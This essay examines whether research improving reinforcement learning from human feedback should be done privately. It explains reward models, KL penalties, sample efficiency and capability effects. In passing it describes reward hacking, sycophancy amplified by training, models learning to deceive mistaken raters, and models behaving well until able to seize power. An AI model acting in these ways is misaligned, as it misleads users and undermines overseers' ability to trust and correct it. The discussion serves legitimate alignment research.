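# Should research on reinforcement learning from human feedback be done in private?

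## What is RLHF, and why was it suggested to study it in private?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) calls it "an important technical and storytelling tool" for bringing machine learning systems into use.

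Much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came from people worried about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers and users want. But a model that does what people want is also a better product, which attracts customers and investors. On 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022) suggested in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* that people working to improve RLHF do so privately. This suggestion is hard to evaluate without knowing how RLHF works.

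### From text predictor to reward model

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text from a large part of the internet. A pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Given "How do I boil an egg?", it may continue with more questions about eggs, because lists of questions are common on web pages.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.

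The contractors then judged answers that the model had written. Judging is easier than writing. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

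From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the rule for training it in its simplest form. For each comparison, the reward model should make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

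Here x is the prompt, r(x, preferred) is the reward model's score for the answer the person chose, and r(x, rejected) is its score for the answer they rejected. The logarithm is natural, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is based on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers the first of two items is σ applied to the first item's score minus the second's. The loss is therefore low when the reward model gives a high probability to the choice the person made.

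Stiennon and colleagues' paper includes a Reddit post by a nervous 20-year-old who is about to go on a first date, cycling to the beach. One machine-written summary mentions the cycling, the nerves and that this is a first date; another leaves all three out. Suppose a labeller prefers the fuller summary, and the reward model scores it 1.2 and the other 0.2 (these scores are invented). The gap is 1.0, which gives a probability of σ(1.0), or 0.73, and a loss of −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the gap would be −1.0, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push almost three times as hard to change the scores. The loss depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as the original pair. This is why both teams shifted the scale afterwards so that human-written answers averaged zero.

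### Training against the reward model

In the last stage nobody rates anything. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training aims to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where y is an answer to prompt x, and E[ r(x, y) ] is the average score of the answers that the model writes. The model in training is π, which one can think of as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀: it is the average, over answers that π writes, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The researchers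 choose β, a positive number that sets the price of moving away.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing the model when it drifts from its starting point. The penalty keeps the model trying varied answers instead of settling on one kind. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, since the scores are less trustworthy elsewhere. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already combined the same kind of penalty with a reward model trained on people's choices among four options.

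The beach date shows how the reward and the penalty oppose each other. Suppose the starting model writes the fuller summary 20% of the time and the thinner one the other 80%. Its average reward is 0.40 and it incurs no penalty. A model that always wrote the fuller summary would get a reward of 1.2, but its divergence from the starting model would be log(1/0.2), or 1.61. With β set to 1, its total would be −0.41, which is worse than not training. The total is highest under that β, at 0.50, when the model writes the fuller summary about 40% of the time. With β at 0.25, the best share rises to 93%. In general, the best mix comes from multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Shlegeris used this result in the discussion under the post to argue that, in the ideal case, RLHF reweights what the model would have written anyway towards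 what its overseer likes.

Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary internet text, because InstructGPT scored worse on some standard language tests without it. In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the unmodified GPT-3.

RLHF is now one part of post-training, the training a model gets after pretraining. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, laboratories use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't require human ratings. Lambert explains that they still use human preferences for questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

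### What there is to improve

Shlegeris gives two examples of research on improving RLHF: raising its sample efficiency and understanding its empirical properties.

Sample efficiency is how much a model improves per human judgement. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* recounts an early and much-cited demonstration in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, each a choice between two options. For summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons. The tasks are too different for the two numbers to rank the methods, but they give an idea of how much human feedback is needed. An advance in sample efficiency would produce equally good summaries from, say, half as many comparisons. Some advances are small. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, found that when they shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted,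 meaning that it fitted the comparisons it had seen at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one ranking together solved this and made the reward model more accurate on new comparisons, with no extra work for the labellers.

Empirical properties are measured regularities in how RLHF behaves, including how it scales and how it fails. Stiennon and colleagues trained models of two sizes and found that people clearly preferred the larger model's summaries, which is evidence that training on human feedback benefits from scale. They also found that their models had learned to write longer summaries, and that correcting for length reduced the models' lead over human-written summaries by about five percentage points. The length finding helps other researchers understand what may be raising a model's score, though it doesn't improve any model by itself.

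### Two senses of the word

People in this debate sometimes disagree because they mean different things by RLHF. In the narrow sense, the feedback comes from unaided people, such as a contractor who reads two answers and picks one. In the broad sense, it comes from any overseer, such as another AI model or a person using AI tools to check the work. Shlegeris thinks that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, with only narrow RLHF would be close to making no safety effort. People cannot give useful feedback on work they do not understand, and where they are mistaken, their feedback trains the model to deceive them. Even perfect feedback would not stop a model that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power. He expects any good alignment plan to include broad RLHF, much as it would include backpropagation, the standard algorithm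 for adjusting a neural network, but he would not call either one a plan.

The term "RLHF" is ambiguous about the technique as well as the overseer. A commenter on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* observed that some people use it only for PPO against a reward model, while others use it for any training on human ratings. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a 2022 model, was apparently trained to imitate the outputs that reviewers had rated highest, so it counts as an RLHF model only under the broader definition.

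RLHF in the broad and narrow senses uses many of the same methods, so keeping an improvement to those methods secret withholds it from both. For example, a better way to train a reward model on contractors' choices will usually work just as well when the choices come from experts with AI assistants.

### What Shlegeris advised

Shlegeris wrote the post because he thought arguments over whether RLHF was a promising alignment strategy or "just capabilities research" mixed up several questions. (Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what people want.) He separated out eleven questions and gave his opinion on each, warning that he had written quickly and had not justified everything.

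One of the eleven questions is whether people should do more research on improving RLHF now. He answers that such research, though not his favourite kind, "probably contributes positively to technical alignment". It also "maybe boosts capabilities", so he thinks it "better to do this research privately". Failing that, he says researchers should at least avoid promoting their results extensively "in the hope of raising more funding". He does not normally recommend that people do this research or that funders pay for it.

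The post describes the benefit as probable and the harm as only possible, and "normally" leaves room for exceptions, so it is not a call for a boycott. Elsewhere in the post he says that he would like RLHF to be more sample-efficient in the year AGI arrives, but that making it more efficient might cause AGI to arrive sooner. He thought it quite plausible that RLHF work, most obviously ChatGPT, had already sped up the development of AGI to a notable degree. He thought this was probably bad, but he was less convinced of that than the typical commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place.

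He was much more favorable towards research that uses RLHF as a building block. His examples are recursive oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, and adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it on them. He called this research promising and expected much of the best alignment work to look like it. One commenter, JanB, objected that these methods also increase capabilities.

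### Doing, publishing and promoting

In a few sentences, Shlegeris advises on whether to do the research, whether to publish it, and whether to promote it. These decisions are separate, but much of the later argument shifts from one to another.

Keeping RLHF research private limits the spread of a capability gain but does not prevent the gain itself. For example, a team might find a way to halve the number of comparisons RLHF needs. The work would take months that the team could have spent on something else, and it would give the team's own organisation a cheaper method. If that organisation sells AI models, the method would improve its products even if nobody outside heard of it.

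A team that publishes its method gives it to everyone who reads the paper, including competitors and safety researchers without the support of a large laboratory. Teams can choose how much to release. Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons and some code with their paper, but another team might describe an idea and keep the data private. Publication is also hard to reverse. OpenAI published its full instructions for the InstructGPT labellers and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered the document and put it back online.

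Promotion means bringing a result to people who would not have read the paper, such as investors, journalists and executives at other companies. It can happen without publication, as when a company demonstrates a product to millions of users but keeps the training details private. A paper can also appear with no publicity. The dispute over how much money ChatGPT drew into AI is therefore mostly about promotion and products, and bears only weakly on whether a team should post a technical paper about why reward models overfit.

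On this reading, the advice is a series of fallbacks. Researchers should preferably work on something else, but if they do work on RLHF, they should keep it private, and if they don't keep it private, they should not use it to raise money. Shlegeris does not specify what "privately" would mean in practice. A result could be known only to its discoverers, shared among several safety groups, or circulated inside a company of a thousand people. These are all private in some sense, but they differ greatly in who can use the result and who can check it.

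Shlegeris also says little in support of the privacy advice, and his direct case for it is a single clause about capabilities. In the comments, the researcher who posts as davidad complained that the post gives detailed reasons for its less controversial answers and hardly any for the one that matters most to decisions, so readers might find it more persuasive on that point than it deserved to be. davidad was referring to the post's favourable opinion of building-block schemes, but the complaint fits the privacy advice at least as well. Shlegeris replied that he had not meant to smuggle anything in, that people do confuse these questions, and that some of the answers davidad considered uncontroversial were controversial to others.

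## What would better RLHF do for alignment?

The question of privacy only matters if research on improving RLHF is worth doing. Buck Shlegeris thinks it probably helps alignment, mainly because more efficient RLHF could let laboratories rely on better judges. Suppose only the best judges available could evaluate an advanced AI system's work well. If RLHF were efficient, a few thousand critiques and labels (judgements such as a choice between two answers) from those people might be enough. A less efficient method might need millions of labels, and the laboratory would have to get most of them from people with less skill and time.

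### The price of careful judgement

Labels can be very cheap. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare video clips one or two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The researchers put the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36, or five hours' work at the US minimum wage.

Other judgements take much longer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where each label may require expert knowledge and careful thought. As an illustration, suppose an expert needs two hours per label, charges $150 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year. The middle row uses the number of comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for their summaries.

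| Labels | Expert hours | Experts working full-time for a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 5 | $1.5 million |
| 64,832 | 129,664 | 65 | $19.4 million |
| 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | $600 million |

A large AI company could perhaps pay the $600 million. Finding 2,000 outstanding experts who would spend a year grading answers is harder, especially if they need to understand how AI systems might mislead them. Even a small organisation could realistically find five such people.

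The calculation assumes that two hours is enough for an expert to tell good work from bad. If it isn't, needing fewer labels doesn't help. This is why Shlegeris says that greater efficiency would not fix either of the main problems he sees with RLHF: overseers who cannot judge the work, and models that behave well until they have a chance to seize power. Efficiency would matter most if someone found a solution to those problems that took too much expert time to be practical.

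### Experts or assisted amateurs?

Shlegeris prefers research that uses RLHF as a building block, such as schemes in which AI systems help people to judge. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Shlegeris's post gives no reason for this preference, and a commenter, JanB, asked why he holds it. JanB expected experts with plenty of time to supervise at least as well as hurried lay people aided by several rounds of debate or similar help. If so, a gain in sample efficiency could be worth as much as the research that Shlegeris ranks above it.

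As JanB pointed out in another comment, any scheme that rewards only a model's outputs, including the more elaborate ones, runs the risk that the model is behaving well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. That risk is therefore not a reason to single out RLHF.

A better reason is that some tasks are too hard even for experts to judge. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who helped to develop RLHF, describes two ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't judge well. One is to train AI systems to help people judge. Judging work should be easier than doing it, an assistant makes judging easier still, and a second assistant can help people check the first. The other is to give feedback on tasks that people can judge well and rely on the model to generalise to the rest. Expert labels alone take the second route. Five thousand excellent judgements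 cover tasks that experts can judge in two hours, and the model has to generalise to anything beyond that. If debate works, the help that AI systems give human judges could improve as the systems do.

JanB's objection is therefore strong for AI systems at about the level of human experts and weaker for systems far beyond that level. Even for those more capable systems, the two kinds of research are partly complementary. If an expert needs an afternoon to judge a debate, the resulting label is very expensive, so anyone who trains a model on debates will want a method that needs few labels.

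Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher who wrote a few of the words in Shlegeris's post, was less favourable. Earlier in 2022 she had explained that safety researchers worked on human feedback partly because they thought it better than fully automated rewards, such as points for winning games or proving theorems. They also needed it to work before they could test methods like debate, and they wanted a realistic baseline for comparison. But she guessed that they should not spend much more time refining plain human feedback, by which she meant finding tricks to improve sample efficiency and running further projects to learn how plain RLHF works. Shlegeris considered the same two kinds of research. Cotra said that most of the practitioners she had talked to agreed with her, and she pointed to OpenAI's work on AI-written critiques as a step towards debate.

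Cotra's argument is about how a small number of safety researchers should spend their time, so it applies equally to unpublished research. It is also a judgement about 2022, when few people worked on safety and the alternatives were barely explored.

### Why start with the basic version?

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early RLHF work at OpenAI, defends it on grounds that don't depend on expert labels. He says that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in the deeper problems that would arise if it worked. A researcher proposing a remedy for a future failure of RLHF would persuade few people if nobody had built RLHF or seen the failure.

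Building basic RLHF also produces parts that later schemes need. Debate and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge harder tasks, both need a way to learn a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. Christiano adds that engineers learn what is feasible by building things. He disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thinks some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants, and that people can build complicated systems in small steps.

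Christiano's other argument is that researchers must observe failures to study them. Researchers can reason about how a model might learn to deceive its raters, but he thinks the safety community puts too much trust in weak arguments of this kind. With RLHF, they can train a model under a weak overseer, then have a stronger one check whether the model has learned to mislead. They may also find that an expected failure does not occur.

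This case is strongest for the first working versions of RLHF, which already existed when Shlegeris wrote. For later work, Christiano says that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He favours, for example, work on getting correct answers where raters cannot easily check them, and on models that seem to have information they leave out of their answers. He also admits that he was wrong to expect debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need, so having RLHF early helped those methods less than he had hoped.

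### How few comparisons are enough?

The 2017 experiments showed that people could give enough feedback to train an agent in a practical amount of time. With only 700 human labels per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Collecting the 900 comparisons for the simulated backflip took less than an hour of human time. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and the result was less elegant.

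Christiano and colleagues thought that reducing the number of labels further was already becoming less valuable, because the 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost only $36 and the computing about $25. At $300 a label, the same labels would cost $1.5 million and the computing cost would hardly matter. Reducing the number of labels is therefore most valuable where judgement is expensive, as in safety work that needs experts and much commercial work.

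Most later research tries to use fewer labels by asking raters better questions. Normally a model writes two answers at random and a person compares them, even if the reward model could already have predicted the choice. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested several alternatives at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 answers, and an algorithm picked two of them to compare. A reward model based on a much larger language model replaced the human rater.

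The best algorithm, double Thompson sampling, used ten small reward models trained on the same feedback, whose scores differed where there was little feedback to learn from. It picked one of the ten at random and took the answer that model scored highest, then repeated this until it had a second, different answer. Both answers therefore had some chance of being the best. Another algorithm chose the pair on which the reward models disagreed most. This worked well at first but later fell behind, perhaps because it kept choosing answers that were clearly poor. With about 3,000 comparisons, double Thompson sampling performed as well as random pairs did with 30,000.

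*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still listed practical algorithms for choosing which questions to ask as an open challenge. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reported faster learning and higher accuracy when labels were scarce, but left full training with human raters to future work.

The largest gain so far comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a language model with nine billion parameters and again used a larger model to simulate the raters. Their baseline ran the usual stages in sequence, with the original language model writing all the answers. Their new method updates the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices, so later comparisons involve answers from an improved model. For each prompt,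 it considers 16 answers and asks the simulated rater to compare the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, measured by disagreement among 100 small networks attached to the reward model.

If the reward model gives an answer a 70% chance of beating its rival, the answer normally receives a training signal of 0.7 − 0.5, or 0.2, and the rival receives −0.2. With these signals, the method's performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive number to every signal prevented the collapse.

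The new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the baseline's performance at 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work on language models typically reported two- to fivefold savings. They fitted a curve to each method's results and projected that the new method would need a million choices to match the baseline at a billion. That thousandfold gain extrapolates to 50 times more choices than the 20,000 at which they measured the tenfold gain.

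A tenfold saving would cut the two million expert labels in the table to 200,000, which would still cost $60 million and occupy 200 experts for a year. Cutting them to 5,000 would take a 400-fold saving. Asghari and colleagues also found that their method's advantage grows with the amount of feedback, so at 5,000 labels it would probably be less than tenfold. And their simulated rater was a reward model, which answers at once and never gets tired or has to look anything up. The experiments are good evidence that laboratories waste many labels, but nobody has shown that a few thousand expert judgements can align a capable model.

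### What happens when training pushes too hard?

Research on RLHF's empirical properties is more directly relevant to safety. A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

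Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised against a proxy, and recorded how the gold score changed.

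They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged: it writes n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α describes how quickly real quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation later reduces it.

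Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n (again, invented numbers). The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and falls to 1.16 with the best of 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The two methods' values of d are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for a given improvement.

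Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger reward models had a smaller β, meaning that these models withstood more optimisation. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Five thousand expert labels would be only two and a half times that threshold, although the threshold comes from older models and from comparisons not selected to be informative.

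Many laboratories later adopted methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise, and that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits them. Penalising long answers, a common remedy for wordy models, did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

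Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how the amount of feedback affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The gain stops growing when either one runs out. To get the most from their data without overoptimising, developers should therefore let K grow in step with log M.

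The formula is closely related to picking the best of many random draws. The tallest of 1,000 randomly chosen people is usually only a little taller than the tallest of 100. Similarly, each additional comparison adds less than the one before. Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained only 57%.

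If the gain were proportional to √(log M), two million comparisons would produce only about 30% more gain than 5,000 would. This figure is rough, since the fitted curves include a constant and two million is outside the tested range. But it is a reason to prefer a few excellent labels to many ordinary ones, because adding ordinary labels helps little and does not correct mistakes that the raters share. The theory assumes that researchers choose the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers are good. Asghari and colleagues chose theirs as they went along, so their much larger savings do not contradict it.

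All these experiments use one model to judge another, so they leave out the difference between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

### Where does sycophancy come from?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. RLHF is a plausible cause, because raters may prefer answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that RLHF increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers.

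The reweighting rule from the previous section shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, and the model then agrees 76% of the time. In the paper's experiments across a range of models and datasets, this kind of difference in reward predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

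Studies have disagreed, however, about whether RLHF is the source of sycophancy. Some found it in models that had only learned to predict text, and others found almost none until later training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think part of the disagreement comes from counting how often a model changes its answer, which depends both on how much a user's claim influences the model and on how sure the model was to begin with.

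They separated the two in 13 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. First they put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much the probability of B changed. Such claims already raised the probability of the suggested answer in every pretrained model, and raised it more when they came from a professor than from an unreliable person. In a second test, they let the model answer and then replied that they didn't think the answer was right. Pretrained models largely kept their answers, but every model with post-training changed its answer more often than its pretrained version did. If the objection named a different answer, most of the post-trained models dropped high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones.

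Models therefore learn to defer to claims during pretraining and to give in to objections during post-training. RLHF is not the only cause of the second habit, since models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning also gave in much more than their pretrained versions. These were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, but the result affects how to reduce sycophancy. Some researchers subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward, assuming that training on preferences caused it. If the sycophancy began in pretraining, the penalty targets the wrong stage, although it might still suppress the behavior.

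### Which findings changed how models are trained?

The clearest change is that developers now collect feedback throughout training. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried collecting it all at the start. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and it received no new comparisons to correct the error.

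By 2022, researchers at Anthropic were periodically updating their models with fresh feedback. Gao and colleagues also recommended this and used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score rises by a further β·d·log k, so four rounds would add about 1.4 times β·d. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which Gao and colleagues had not tested.

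Limits on how far a model may move from its starting point are also standard, and Aouad and colleagues describe them as a consensus. But developers were already using one such limit, the KL penalty, before anyone carefully measured overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they warned that this result could depend on their settings. Research on overoptimisation has mainly given developers a better idea of where to set the limit.

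Choosing informative comparisons has had less visible influence. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues wrote that RLHF systems typically still used random pairs, and neither of the Google DeepMind papers reports using the new methods in a released product. Asghari and colleagues chose not to publish enough detail for others to reproduce their results, so a safety group wanting to try the method with expert raters would have to work out much of it again.

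## How much does RLHF research raise AI capabilities?

RLHF research can raise capabilities in several ways. It can make feedback cheaper, and a method that lets a safety group train a model on a few thousand expert judgements lets a company's product team do the same. RLHF can also draw out abilities that a pretrained model has but rarely uses, and it may add abilities that the model lacked. A laboratory that knows how to make large models useful also has more reason to train larger ones. The likely size of the effect differs greatly between these routes.

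### What InstructGPT's raters preferred

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), each starting from a GPT-3 model of the same size. Labellers compared the models' answers to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

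The extra training took far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning of that model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RLHF took 60, together 1.8% of the pretraining compute. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones, at least for OpenAI's customers.

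RLHF was responsible for only part of the improvement. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good answers. (Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt.) Supervised fine-tuning helped more than the prompt did, and RLHF helped further. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Paul Christiano thought that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF for commercial purposes, and that the difference between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and its RLHF-trained successor was real but modest.

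Most of the improvement seems to have come from abilities that GPT-3 already had. More than 96% of the training prompts were in English, but InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story ideas, and InstructGPT wrote the story. The forty contractors worked almost entirely in English, so InstructGPT's ability to use French must have come from GPT-3. When the researchers asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 sometimes replied with a set of multiple-choice options. It still answered the question about half the time, and InstructGPT did so more reliably.

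Drawing out abilities still counts as raising capabilities, because people can use only what a model will do. Some of these uses are harmful. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with other questions, while InstructGPT offered tips. InstructGPT also wrote far more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be biased.

### Raters' preference and general ability

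The labellers' choices show how well a model did what OpenAI's customers asked for in 2021 and early 2022. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of those requests, and classification and question answering about 18%. A model can win such a comparison by keeping to the requested length or by answering instead of rambling, even if it has no knowledge that the other model lacks. Results differ on tests with fixed answers. The scores below are for 175-billion-parameter models given a few worked examples in the prompt, and higher is better.

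| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

RLHF alone made the model worse on all four tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of drop an alignment tax, and they worried that a large one would tempt developers to leave capable models unaligned. The third term in InstructGPT's objective rewards the model for still predicting internet text, and adding it reversed most of the drop.

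Without worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT scored much lower on DROP than GPT-3 of the same size (15.2 against 27.5), and lower than the GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters (17.7). Much of this gap is probably due to format, since DROP rewards short exact answers and the gap nearly closes when the prompt includes examples of them. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3, making up information 21% of the time rather than 41%.

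### Measuring an improvement in computing power

To compare improvements of different kinds, researchers sometimes ask how much more training compute (computing power) would have brought the same benefit. Let S(C) be the score of an ordinary model trained with compute C, and S*(C) the score of a model trained with the same compute that also has the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is the number k for which

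S(k · C) = S*(C)

Suppose a test score rises by 10 points whenever training compute increases tenfold. An improvement that adds 7 points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.7, or about 5, and one that adds 13 points has a gain of about 20.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues applied this measure to published results on methods that developers use after a model's initial training. They sorted the methods into five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps), solution selection and data generation. Most methods had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Where a method needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

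RLHF is not one of the five types, so these figures do not measure its effect. The closest type is solution selection, in which a model writes several answers and the best is chosen. A reward model trained on human comparisons can make the choice, as in best-of-n sampling. The estimates still show that cheap work after pretraining can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues add that such methods may be hard to govern, because many organisations could apply them to a powerful model. The same concern applies to published RLHF methods, because a small company that could never afford to pretrain a leading model can still use a better method to fine-tune one.

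InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain depends almost entirely on the test. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so training compute was roughly proportional to size. Judged by labellers' preferences, the gain was therefore more than 100. On HellaSwag, where GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters scored 67.7, extending the line through the scores of two GPT-3 sizes gives a gain of about 2.4. The same calculation for DROP gives about 0.3, so InstructGPT did about as well as a GPT-3 with 50 billion parameters would have. The HellaSwag and DROP figures are rough because each rests on two points. Still, citing the hundredfold gain as a measure of how far RLHF advanced AI in general means choosing the most favourable of three very different figures.

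Applying estimates from 2022 or 2023 to current models would also be a mistake. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In an invented example, a design change helps as much as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by four in a run of 10^25.

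### When a program checks the answer

RL with verifiable rewards can use the same objective as InstructGPT, but it needs no human raters because a program computes the reward. The model writes an answer y to a problem x, and r(x, y) is 1 if the program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. In mathematics the program might compare the final number with a known solution, and in coding it might run tests. Training then makes accepted answers more likely, and developers can keep the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

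A right answer scores one point more than a wrong one, the same gap as between the two beach-date summaries, so the earlier arithmetic applies here too. With β at 0.25, a model that starts out right 20% of the time should end up right 93% of the time.

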